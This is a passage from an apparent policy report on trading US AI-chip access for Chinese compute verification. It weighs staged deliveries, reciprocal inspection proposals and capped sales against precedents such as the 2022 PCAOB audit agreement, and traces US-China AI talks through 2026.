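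Belfield says this would give China a path to chips, which the present controls do not. The path is uncertain because members could "reassess" a state that came into compliance, but Belfield does not say they would have to sell to it. He also thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, because of the general rivalry, fears of Chinese espionage and Chinese anger at the chip controls. China would then be submitting its data centres to a body in which its rivals had all the votes. The offer would be more credible if sales resumed automatically after a fixed period unless the agency found a specific violation, and if China helped choose the decision-makers.

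Staged deliveries would reduce how much each side had to trust the other. In the earlier example, China would lose 4 units if it disclosed everything first and Washington then refused to deliver the chips. If the two sides split the exchange into four equal steps, with chips arriving after each inspection, China would risk only 1 unit at a time. Washington would also have more to lose by cheating early, because it would forfeit the later inspections.

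Libya's instalments to the Lockerbie families followed this principle. Staging can also fail, as it did in a 1994 agreement between the United States and North Korea. North Korea froze its plutonium programme under inspection in return for yearly fuel oil and two power reactors. The reactors were the largest part of the reward, and the first was due in 2003, but workers did not pour its first concrete until August 2002, eight years after the agreement. The agreement collapsed a few months later, after the United States accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme.

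Chip disclosure is also hard to divide into equal steps. A complete inventory might require China to give up 3 of its 4 units at the first step, because it would expose the smuggling routes, while later visits would mostly confirm the inventory. Washington would then have to offer more at the beginning, perhaps an amnesty for smuggled chips and a large first delivery. China could instead start by disclosing the chips its companies bought legally, which already appear in the sellers' records, and disclose the rest after both governments have kept a few promises.

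### Reciprocal inspection

China would need less faith in American promises if it could inspect American data centres and withdraw its own cooperation when it found a breach. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft agreement of this kind. The institute wants governments to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. The United States and China would be the first members of the council running the agreement, and each could independently verify the other's compliance.

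The draft would ban any new training run that used more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues removes the main reason for open-ended denial. They acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead, so it would no longer need to withhold chips to protect it. China would gain mostly through limits on American AI (L) and much less through imported chips (R), since it could use them to run existing models but not to train much larger ones. It would also have to reveal nearly all its compute, including the smuggled chips. The draft includes a staged path to the full agreement, but Scher and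 colleagues say the political will for it does not exist yet. The American officials who would have to make the promise currently want the largest possible lead.

*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes a different reciprocal bargain called Plan A. It presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a blogger who helped with the writing, the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, find an estimated 98.5 per cent of existing ones, and move them to data centres that both could audit. China would agree because it shared American fears about AI and, since it was losing the race, would welcome an enforced tie.

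Plan A would let world compute keep growing and would raise China's share of it. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* puts the shares before the deal at 80 per cent for the United States and 8 per cent for China. By 2040 they would be 35 and 20 per cent. China would go from a tenth of American compute to more than half, far more relief than any American official has offered.

To discourage cheating, each country would put its new data centres where the other could reach them, America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada. The chips would stop working without regular approval from the rival government. If the deal failed, both sides would destroy the new data centres and rely on stored chips, in the same proportions as before. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the aim is to restore the position before the deal.

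That protects the United States much better than it protects China. Both countries would lose a lot of compute if the deal broke down, but the United States would regain its tenfold advantage and China would lose most of what it had gained. An American president who cared mainly about the lead might even prefer a breakdown. China would respond by threatening the American data centres in Mongolia, but Forethought doubts that either government would carry out such a threat, since it would lose its own data centres too. The LessWrong post *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* also objects that either side could use the same power for purposes unrelated to AI safety.

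*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, cites a colleague's estimate that a deal like this has about a 50 per cent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, it is about 7 per cent annually, and the deal has a 76 per cent chance of surviving four years. That would be enough for China to accept in the earlier example, where p had to be above 0.5. But the estimate assumes both governments have already decided they want the deal. The project's own estimate of the chance that anything like Plan A will happen at all is only 5 to 20 per cent.

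### Capped sales

Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Noah Tan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, propose a rule that would be easier for Washington to accept. The United States would sell China chips about as good as the best that Chinese companies mass-produce. It would limit the number so that total American compute, which they estimate is now nine to twelve times China's, stayed around eight or nine times. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wants a stricter version in which sales stop whenever the ratio falls below ten to one.

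A published formula would be more predictable than the reversals of the past two years. But the amount China could import would depend on its capability, not its conduct. Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 10, and Washington sets a ratio of eight to one. China may then have 12.5 units, so it can import 2.5. If its own factories add 2.5 units while American compute stays the same, it can import none. The chips on offer would also be weaker than the H200, which Beijing has mostly refused. Phillips-Robins and Tan rate the H200 as about a third more powerful than Huawei's 910C.

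The proposal could give China a reason to offer inspections, though it does not require them. Washington would have to estimate how much compute China has, and estimates differ widely. In 2025 the Trump administration thought Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips that year, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the number at about 800,000. In the example, if American analysts think China has between 9 and 12 units and cautious officials assume 12, China may import only 0.5. If inspectors confirmed that it had 9, it could import 3.5, or seven times as much. Inspection would gain China nothing if it had 12, so it would have a reason to invite inspectors only if it had less compute than Washington assumed.

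### Relief that cannot be taken back

Unlike most things that governments grant and withdraw, chips keep working after a government changes its mind about allowing their sale. Phillips-Robins and Tan think that DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips that reached China before the 2023 controls. This is a serious problem for Washington, since China could collect its chips and then expel the inspectors. It also gives Beijing the best assurance available, because no later president can take back chips that are already in Chinese data centres.

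| Form of relief | How Washington could withdraw it | How safe it is for China |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chips | It could only stop future deliveries | Safe once delivered, though the chips age |
| Chips that need regular American approval | Withhold the approval | Unsafe, since they could stop at once |
| Chipmaking machines | Stop parts and repairs | Safe for a while, then declining |
| Rented compute abroad | Change the licence rules | Unsafe, since China never holds the chips |
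| Limits on American AI | Leave the agreement | Unsafe, though inspectors might give warning |

Belfield's first answer to Washington's problem is that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because they become outdated quickly, so a buyer that wants to stay competitive has to keep the seller satisfied. This argument may be weaker in future than when he made it in 2024, because Chinese chips are improving. His second answer is a processor on the chip that would slow or stop it unless it kept receiving a signed certificate. That would let Washington disable chips it had already delivered, but it would also be the remote shutdown function that Beijing accused Nvidia of building into the H20. Plan A's version is fairer because American chips would depend on Chinese approval too, but a mutual arrangement like that could not cover a one-sided sale.

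The two governments would disagree about when the chips should be delivered, as well as how much relief China should get for accepting verification. Trump leaves office in January 2029, so an agreement signed in early 2027 would have about two years before his successor could abandon it. China should want most of its chips within those two years, since they would keep working even if the next president ended the agreement. Washington should want to spread deliveries over a longer period, because the prospect of more chips would be its main means of getting China to keep admitting inspectors.

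## When China accepted foreign inspectors under threat of exclusion

In 2022 China agreed to two kinds of American inspection that it had obstructed for years. It let American regulators read the working papers of Chinese auditors, and it let American export officials visit companies that had bought controlled goods. In both cases Washington had threatened a penalty and set a deadline. In the 1980s and 1990s, China had promised to restrain its nuclear and missile exports while Washington was withholding satellite launches and reactor sales. These episodes are the closest precedents for trading access to American goods for verification, although the 2022 inspectors saw much less than a visitor to a chip factory would.

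### Auditors' papers

Companies listed on American exchanges must publish accounts checked by an outside auditor. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect those auditors, including foreign ones. Its inspectors choose a few audits and read the working papers, the notes and evidence behind the auditor's opinion. Most countries reached agreements with the board, but China did not. *Updates on Audit Oversight Cooperation Between U.S. PCAOB and Chinese Authorities* (Lee, 2022) describes 2009 Chinese rules that required Chinese officials to lead any on-site inspection or supply the results themselves. Beijing said its companies' books contained state secrets, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s securities regulator signals willingness to work with US over audit inspections*.

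In 2016 the two governments tried a pilot inspection of one mainland accounting firm. China faced no penalty at the time for refusing full access, and its authorities withheld some papers and blacked out parts of others, so the PCAOB could not finish the inspection.

The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, signed on 18 December 2020, required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to ban trading in a company if the PCAOB found for three consecutive years that a foreign government was blocking inspections of the company's auditor. The count began with 2021, so the first bans could come in 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022) put the number of exposed Chinese companies at about 200, worth about $1.3 trillion in total.

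China began to shift its position slightly before the law passed. In June 2020, a month after the Senate approved the bill, Yi Huiman, the head of the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), said the two sides could "definitely find a way" to cooperate and suggested joint inspections, according to Caixin Global's *China Was Never an Obstacle to US Getting Audit Working Papers* (2020). Joint inspections under Chinese leadership were roughly what the 2009 rules already allowed. On 16 December 2021 the PCAOB (2021) formally found that China was blocking its inspections, which used up the first of the three years. In March 2022 the SEC began naming the companies at risk, and the PCAOB opened three investigations of Chinese and Hong Kong firms. The CSRC started passing documents to the PCAOB in April.

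The two sides signed a protocol on 26 August 2022. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) lists what China agreed to. The board alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect. Its staff could see complete papers, keep what they needed, and question anyone who had worked on the audits. According to Lee, the board could also pass what it learned to the SEC for enforcement.

Chinese officials described the same agreement differently. According to CGTN's *Chinese authorities sign agreement with U.S. on audit oversight* (2022), they said that the two sides would coordinate inspection plans in advance, that the Americans would get papers through the Chinese regulator, and that Chinese officials would take part in interviews. The governments have not published the text, reportedly at China's request. The Congressional Research Service warned that the differences between the two accounts might let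 Beijing slow inspectors down or steer them away from sensitive companies.

### What the inspectors saw

According to its *FACT SHEET* (2022) of 15 December, the PCAOB sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks between September and November 2022. They inspected two firms, KPMG Huazhen on the mainland and PwC in Hong Kong. They began with five audits, then added two in which the firms had assisted another auditor and an eighth because of something one firm disclosed on the first day. The staff read thousands of pages and twice tested whether China would hand over documents by a deadline, which it did. By 11 November they had also taken the scheduled testimony.

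The board deliberately chose the kinds of audits China had previously refused to open, such as those of large state-owned companies. The Congressional Research Service had noted in September that the first batch included no companies managed directly by the central government. Both statements may be true, since local governments also own large companies and the board later added to its selection.

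On 15 December 2022 the board ruled that it had complete access and cancelled its finding of the previous year. In its own account, published in English by Mondo Visione as *China Securities Regulatory Commission Officials Answered Reporter Question* (2022), the CSRC still described plans made after "thorough communication and coordination" and special treatment of personal data. In the American account, nobody consulted China about what to inspect and nobody withheld anything. Each government could tell its own public that it had kept to its principles, which probably reduced the political damage from yielding (T in the decision rule).

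The first results were embarrassing. The Accountant reported serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG Huazhen audits and three of the four from PwC Hong Kong. In November 2023 the board fined PwC's Chinese and Hong Kong firms a total of $7 million because staff had shared answers to training tests. China kept admitting the inspectors. This is the strongest evidence of willingness in China's record, by the standard set at the start that a willing government lets inspectors back in after an awkward finding.

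Inspections have also moved closer to where the audit papers are kept. In October 2026 the board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days on the mainland, watched inspections in Shanghai and met the head of the CSRC, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) calls this the first mainland visit by a head of the board since the agreement took effect. The American side said it had not lowered its standards and that continued cooperation depended on full access.

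### Did the threat do it?

The PCAOB credits the 2020 law for its access. It has an institutional reason to praise a law that gave it leverage, but the Congressional Research Service also thought the law had probably prompted the agreement. The timing fits, since almost two decades of negotiation had produced one failed pilot, and China then signed about 20 months after the law. Beijing also had reason to calm investors, because Chinese technology shares had fallen steeply by the spring of 2022. But fear of delisting was part of what worried those investors, so the fall in shares is only weak evidence against the threat's influence.

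The law was also well designed to make p high, because complying greatly reduced the chance of punishment. If Chinese officials thought that refusal carried a 90 per cent chance of delisting and compliance a 10 per cent chance, p would have been 0.8, well above the 0.5 that China needed in the illustrative case. The PCAOB (2022) could also reverse its finding at once if China obstructed it again, and at the end of December 2022 Congress shortened the countdown from three years to two. Washington therefore did not have to keep punishing China to retain its leverage.

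Compliance protected Chinese companies only from this ban. In January 2021 the New York Stock Exchange removed three Chinese telecommunications companies under a presidential order about military links, which audit inspections could not have resolved. In March 2026, 18 members of the Senate Banking Committee from both parties asked the SEC to examine Chinese listings as a security risk, according to 自由財經's *美兩黨議員齊聲 籲SEC限制中企進入美資本市場*. The Tribune's *US lawmakers seek curbs on Chinese companies trading in American markets* reports that in July two senior Republicans asked the SEC to restrict companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military. A Chinese official might conclude that inspections had given Chinese companies four quiet years, or that Americans who wanted them out would find another reason. Most Chinese companies are still listed, so the first conclusion has more support.

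### Visits to importers

The Commerce Department's end-use checks, in which American officials visit buyers of controlled goods, are narrower. Under a 2004 understanding between the two governments, China's commerce ministry arranges these visits and its officials accompany the Americans. For about two years before October 2022, during the pandemic, the ministry arranged few or none.

When BIS cannot confirm that a buyer is genuine, it can put the buyer on its Unverified List. Suppliers can then no longer use licence exemptions for sales to that buyer, and must get a signed statement from it before shipping. In February 2022 BIS added 33 Chinese organisations, including two subsidiaries of WuXi Biologics, a private-sector company that makes drugs for other firms. BIS had not been able to check how the subsidiaries used imported filters and controllers for bioreactors. WuXi Biologics' shares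 fell by more than a fifth that day.

On 7 October 2022, the day of the first sweeping chip controls, Matthew Axelrod, the official in charge of export enforcement, set a timetable in a memorandum. If a foreign government prevented a check for 60 days after BIS requested it, BIS would begin moving the company onto the Unverified List. If the government still prevented the check after another 60 days, BIS would begin moving the company onto the much harsher Entity List, where suppliers need a licence. A company could therefore be blacklisted about four months after a request because its government had blocked the check.

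Chinese officials began arranging visits. On 15 December, ten weeks after the memorandum, BIS removed 25 Chinese organisations from the Unverified List because it had completed its checks. In August 2023 it removed another 27, a few days before Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo flew to Beijing. The timing suggests that both governments also wanted the trip to succeed, but BIS again cited completed checks.

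Russia received the same threat but kept blocking visits, so in December 2022 BIS moved nine Russian organisations onto the Entity List. The United States had already cut off most technology exports to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, so it had little left to threaten. Chip denial could weaken American leverage over China in the same way, because a buyer that expects no further shipments has no reason to allow inspections of the chips it already has.

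A successful inspection could clear a company that BIS merely knew too little about, but not one that Washington had decided to hold back. BIS put Yangtze Memory, a leading maker of memory chips, on the Unverified List on 7 October and on the Entity List on 15 December, saying the company might pass American goods to blacklisted buyers such as Huawei. On the same day in December, BIS blacklisted Cambricon, which designs AI processors, citing its field and its links to China's military modernisation.

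Cooperation was still not automatic. In December 2023 BIS added 13 more Chinese companies to the Unverified List because it had been unable to verify them. It is harder to establish how readily Beijing has arranged visits since then. But China kept admitting American officials for a year after the chip controls began, which is evidence against the view that denying China chips makes every kind of inspection politically impossible.

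### Satellites and reactors

The older bargains concerned what China sold to other countries. In *Reluctant Restraint* (2007), the political scientist Evan Medeiros traces how China came to limit its exports of nuclear technology and missiles. He finds that American pressure and inducements were a consistent and important influence. Other influences were China's gradual acceptance that proliferation harmed its own security and a growing community of Chinese arms-control specialists.

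Nuclear cooperation was the larger inducement. The United States and China signed an agreement in July 1985 that would let American companies sell reactors to China. Congress then required the president to certify that China was not helping other countries acquire nuclear weapons, and it added more conditions after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The agreement went unused for more than 12 years.

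In early 1996 American officials learned that a Chinese state company had sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets for uranium centrifuges. The United States froze new export financing for China, and on 11 May China promised not to assist nuclear facilities outside international safeguards. The next year China issued nuclear export regulations, joined a committee of nuclear suppliers and privately assured the United States that it would not start new nuclear projects in Iran. President Clinton made the certification in January 1998, and the 1985 agreement took effect that March.

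Satellite launches gave the United States similar leverage over China's missile sales. China wanted to earn foreign currency by launching American-made satellites, which needed American export licences. The Reagan administration approved the first of these in September 1988, days after Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci received assurances in Beijing about missile sales to the Middle East. In 1991 the Bush administration restricted satellite exports because of Chinese missile dealings with Pakistan, then lifted the restrictions in March 1992 after China promised in writing to observe the main international guidelines on missile exports. The Clinton administration restricted satellite exports again in August 1993, also over Pakistan, and agreed to lift the sanctions in October 1994 after China made a more specific promise. In November 2000 China made a broader pledge and said it would publish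 missile export rules, which it did in August 2002.

The main objection to a favourable reading is that Washington had to keep trading concessions for similar promises. Shirley Kan, a specialist at the Congressional Research Service, spent years cataloguing American reports of Chinese transfers that continued after the pledges. Medeiros accepts that progress was slower on missiles than on nuclear exports, partly because Beijing linked its missile sales to American arms sales to Taiwan. Another objection is that pressure may not have been the main cause. Ann Kent's *Beyond Compliance* (2007) gives more weight to what China learned from taking part in international organisations, and Johnston's explanation that China signed the test ban out of concern for its image could also apply here. The dates of the sanctions and the promises match too closely for pressure to be irrelevant. But China's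 restraint lasted better on nuclear exports, where it had also joined a treaty and an international agency, than on missiles.

The larger weakness of these cases as evidence about compute verification is that China promised to change its exports and the United States checked those promises with its own intelligence. No inspector could visit Chinese exporters to see what they were shipping. China came closest to granting access at its satellite launch sites, where it let American guards and monitors stay with the satellites. Their job was to protect American secrets from Chinese engineers, so China admitted foreigners to a military-run base but was not asked to show them much.

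After two Chinese launches of American satellites failed in the mid-1990s, American companies gave Chinese engineers advice that investigators thought could improve missiles. Congress moved satellites back under the stricter export controls for weapons in 1998, and the launches soon stopped. China's missile exports were not the main reason the trade ended.

### Chemical plants

China has accepted more intrusive monitoring under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It signed in January 1993 and ratified in April 1997, just before the treaty entered into force. Members declare any chemical weapons, former weapons plants, and civilian factories that make or use certain chemicals. Inspectors from an international organisation in The Hague then check the declarations on site. China declared former production facilities and, by its own count, has received several hundred inspections.

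Under the treaty, a member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, declared or not. The inspected state cannot refuse, although three quarters of the treaty's executive council can block a request within 12 hours. China argued during the negotiations that such inspections were open to abuse. The final text lets the inspected state limit what inspectors see by covering equipment, putting papers away or showing only a random selection of rooms, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to show that it is complying. No member used challenge inspections in the treaty's first 25 years, so nobody knows whether China would admit inspectors to a secret military site.

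No government was withholding a strategic technology to make China join. The treaty did contain a milder form of exclusion, under which members stopped selling some chemicals to non-members after three years. However, that rule applied to every country, and joining ended it. China also gained because the treaty obliged Japan to destroy the large numbers of chemical shells it had left in China in 1945. China said it had no chemical weapons of its own. If so, it gave up very little by joining (F was close to zero).

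The obligations are mutual, so inspectors visit American plants too, but a 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. In its compliance reports, the United States has questioned whether China declared all its past weapons work. The arrangement has lasted almost 30 years despite these doubts on both sides. The comparison with AI computing is limited, though, because China can show that a chemical plant has nothing to do with weapons without revealing how far it lags behind other countries.

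### The refusal over Wuhan

In July 2021 the World Health Organization proposed a further study of how the Covid-19 pandemic began, including audits of laboratories in Wuhan. International experts had visited the city the previous winter and spent a few hours at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. On 22 July the deputy head of China's health commission, Zeng Yixin, rejected the plan, saying it showed arrogance towards science.

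Other governments were pressing China hard, and the United States had ordered its intelligence agencies to investigate. But nobody had threatened a specific penalty that the audits would lift, or offered to open comparable laboratories elsewhere on the same terms. The audits could have exposed China to blame for millions of deaths, and even a favourable finding might not have convinced its accusers. China therefore risked a great deal by disclosing, for only a vague reward.

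### Comparing the cases

| Case | Specific threat | Clear exit | Secrecy of the information | Bodies inspected | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit inspections | Yes, a trading ban after a fixed count of years | Yes, for that ban | Low to moderate | Mostly private accounting firms | On paper |
| End-use checks | Yes, two 60-day periods | Yes, unless Washington had other objections | Low | Importers, many of them private | No |
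| Nuclear and satellite bargains | Usually | Partly, since new disputes reopened them | High for arms sales, but without inspections | State exporters, through foreign intelligence | No |
| Chemical treaty | Only general trade limits on non-members | Yes, by joining | Moderate, with protection for secrets | State and private plants | Yes |
| Wuhan laboratories, refused | No | No | Very high | State laboratories | No |

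China agreed to inspection when it had a clear way to avoid the penalty and the information was not very secret. These two conditions mostly occur together, so five cases are too few to tell which mattered more. The audit dispute comes closest to separating them, because the papers requested in 2016 and 2022 were of the same kind, while the threat and the way to avoid it changed. This supports the idea that a specific, avoidable penalty can persuade Beijing to accept inspection when the information is only modestly sensitive.

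Reciprocity in practice does not seem to have been necessary for the modest inspections. Chinese officials insisted on reciprocity in the audit protocol and described it as equally binding on both sides, according to China Justice Observer's *China and U.S. Sign Audit Oversight Cooperation Agreement* (2022). But hardly any American companies list their shares in China, so Chinese inspectors had little to inspect. The clause probably mattered more for appearances than for information. Under the chemical treaty, reciprocity was real, and China accepted routine visits to its own industrial plants.

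The threats of 2022 also differ from chip denial because they put at risk something Chinese companies already had, either a listing in New York or easy access to American suppliers. China has already spent four years learning to do without the chips it is denied. This difference fits the general finding that threats succeed more often than sanctions already in force.

### Why a chip factory is a harder test

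Chinese officials could decide in advance what the auditors' working papers would contain. After years of citing state secrets, the CSRC said in August 2022 that the papers generally held none. Lee notes that draft Chinese rules had dropped an earlier passage about handling secrets in such papers, which may mean the government expected auditors to keep secrets out of them in future. A chip factory can't keep its secrets out of an inspection in the same way, because an inspector sent to establish its output would probably also learn its yield.

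China could also take sensitive companies out of the inspectors' reach. Two weeks before the protocol, five of its largest state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York exchange. Lee thinks this probably signalled that security outweighed the benefits of an American listing. The makers of China's AI chips were hardly exposed, since Huawei has never sold shares to the public and SMIC had left the New York exchange in 2019. A company can legally avoid future inspections by leaving an exchange, whereas removing a data centre from a compute declaration would be the violation that inspectors were looking for.

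American officials also started with a complete list of auditors in 2022. Every Chinese company on an American exchange files accounts naming its auditor, and about 30 Chinese firms audited them all. For end-use checks, BIS starts with an American product and a named buyer. Inspectors in both systems can test a sample without asking what else exists. Inspectors under a compute agreement would have to account for all of China's chips, including smuggled and Chinese-made ones.

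The consequences of a bad finding also differ. When the PCAOB found poor audits, it fined accountants and told their firms to improve, which China's own regulators could find useful. Audit inspections serve investors, who gain when a Chinese company turns out to be sound. But the officials who run the chip controls want Chinese factories to produce less, so they could use an inspector's findings against a factory.

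Existing end-use checks could provide a closer test with little effort. By late 2026 Nvidia had sold a limited number of licensed H200s to Chinese companies, and American officials can ask to see licensed goods. They could ask to count those chips in an Alibaba or ByteDance data centre, and later ask to return. Beijing's response would be better evidence about data-centre visits than the audit case is. The checks would still leave the factories untested, because counting imported chips doesn't measure how many China makes.

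## How denial affects trust, and China's conduct in AI talks

If American officials asked to count licensed H200s in a Chinese data centre, Beijing's answer would depend partly on why it thought they were asking. Denying China chips can make a safety proposal look like another way of holding the country back, and can make a Chinese leader who accepts one look weak. Chinese negotiators have voiced this kind of distrust in official AI talks since 2024, but they have also agreed to several modest steps while most of the chip controls were in force.

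### Why a safety proposal can look like containment

Beijing has to judge whether Washington mainly fears dangerous AI or mainly wants to stay ahead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese officials initially think the United States is equally likely to be hostile or cautious. They also think a hostile United States would restrict chips with 90 per cent probability and a cautious one with 45 per cent. Once the United States restricts chips, they should raise their estimate of the chance that it is hostile from one half to two thirds.

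Washington then proposes a safety agreement. If Chinese officials think a cautious government would do this 80 per cent of the time and a hostile one 40 per cent, the proposal lowers their estimate of the chance that Washington is hostile back to one half. Without the chip controls, the same proposal would have lowered their estimate to one third.

The proposal reassures Chinese officials only because a cautious government is more likely than a hostile one to make it. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap". If they think a hostile government would be just as likely to make the proposal, they learn nothing from it and their suspicion stays at two thirds.

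The same arithmetic suggests further controls add less distrust than the first ones did. Officials who already put the chance of hostility at 95 per cent would raise it only to about 97 after another restriction. Easing the controls may not restore much trust either, because Beijing can attribute the H200 sales to Nvidia's lobbying and the 25 per cent fee rather than to goodwill.

In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting (2026), a fellow at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing, accepts that the most advanced models pose real cyber, biological and chemical risks. But Dong argues that terms such as "responsible scaling" and "frontier threshold" also shield American companies and give export controls "a respectable name". As a result, listeners in Beijing struggle to tell a warning about danger from an excuse to shut out a competitor.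 Their suspicion is reasonable, since one aim of the 2024 chip rules was to impair China's chip industry.

Denial also benefits Huawei and SMIC, which sell more when their customers can't buy from Nvidia. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent would gain from a deal that brought in foreign chips, but Beijing largely sided with the domestic chipmakers over the H200. The chipmakers and their supporters in government would have reason to oppose trading verification for looser export controls, because inspectors could expose factory secrets and looser controls would bring back a strong competitor. There is no direct evidence that they have lobbied against inspections.

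In the decision rule, distrust can therefore increase the harm from disclosure (I) and the political damage from yielding (T), and lower the probability China assigns to lasting relief (p).

### Public opinion and the cost of yielding

Chinese leaders do not face competitive elections, but they may still worry that yielding to Washington will look humiliating. Researchers have studied such reactions with survey experiments that give randomly chosen groups different versions of the same events to read.

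Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe ran two of these experiments in China for *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), which concerned territorial and maritime disputes. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when their government had explicitly threatened to use force. But they approved of vague threats that the government did not act on, and of restraint that it justified by promising future success.

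In *Can China Back Down?* (2018), Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston described to survey respondents a crisis over islands that both China and Japan claim. Respondents were more willing to accept de-escalation when Chinese leaders appealed to the country's peaceful identity, cited the economic costs of conflict or accepted UN mediation. An American military threat did not make them more willing to accept it.

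Timothy Frye's *Economic Sanctions and Public Opinion* (2019) studies a policy closer to chip denial, but its two surveys took place in Russia. Information about Western sanctions reduced respondents' support for the countries imposing them. It did not increase support for the Russian government, and it reduced that support among some groups.

None of these studies asked about chips or foreign inspectors. The Chinese respondents considered military disputes, which probably arouse much stronger feelings than a count of servers would. All three studies also predate the October 2022 controls. People living under an authoritarian government may also hide their criticism of it.

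The results still suggest that Beijing could make a concession acceptable at home if it controlled how the public heard about it. It did something similar with the audit agreement, which it described as equal and coordinated in advance. A public American ultimatum would make this harder, while a request from an international body might make it easier.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi authorised official AI talks when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, seven months after Washington tightened the chip rules. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. China also said in its official summary at the time that it had objected to American restrictions on its AI sector.

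The complaint could support either side of the argument about chip denial. It may show that anger at the controls pushed safety off the agenda, and also that Beijing wanted relief from them enough to ask for it, which would mean Washington had something to trade.

Chinese officials may also have had little interest in the subject. Sullivan thinks they found loss of control abstract because Chinese companies were focused on applying AI in industry. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and attended the talks, doubts that Beijing was as uninterested as it claimed.

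On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster 央视新闻, says they also agreed to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The agreement still allows either country to use AI in nuclear command systems, for example to detect an incoming missile or advise a commander, and gives neither country a way to check what the other is doing.

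China agreed to the nuclear statement while all the chip controls of 2022 and 2023 were in force, so the controls did not prevent it from making a declaration that required little of it. The United States tightened the controls again 16 days later.

Official AI talks then stopped until 2026. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but it did not seem particularly interested. At least part of the delay therefore came from Washington, so chip denial alone does not explain it.

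### Three summits in 2026

Washington's attitude changed after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. The company initially limited access to selected institutions because the model was exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that, before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, shared alarm over Mythos had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel. During the visit, Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

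The first session of the US-China AI talks took place in September under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the session, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026).

Trump then received Xi at the White House on 24 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' summaries of the meeting, which agree on almost everything except whether to call the technology AI or "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. According to the summaries, the two countries would exchange views on the technology's risks and benefits, meet again in November and set up a channel for communicating about incidents.

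Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the announcement left unclear which incidents would be serious enough to raise through the channel and what each government would have to report. Paul Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report such accidents to them.

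It is also unclear whether the channel is working. Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society, told the Chinese state broadcaster that he understood it was already running by early October. But The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, published shortly before the November summit, describes the hotline as an idea the leaders still had to bring closer to completion.

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also warned against illusions about the countries' differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). United Daily News reported that the governments had scheduled the next dialogue for 27 November.

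Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That is broader than the promise made in Lima, which covered only human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

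China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a more general version. It reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal limits on AI. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

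### Talks without inspectors

China has not accepted any compute verification in the outcomes the two governments have announced. Each activity below would reveal something different.

| Activity | What China would reveal | How the United States could check it | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Its views on AI risks | It could only compare them with China's conduct | Begun in September |
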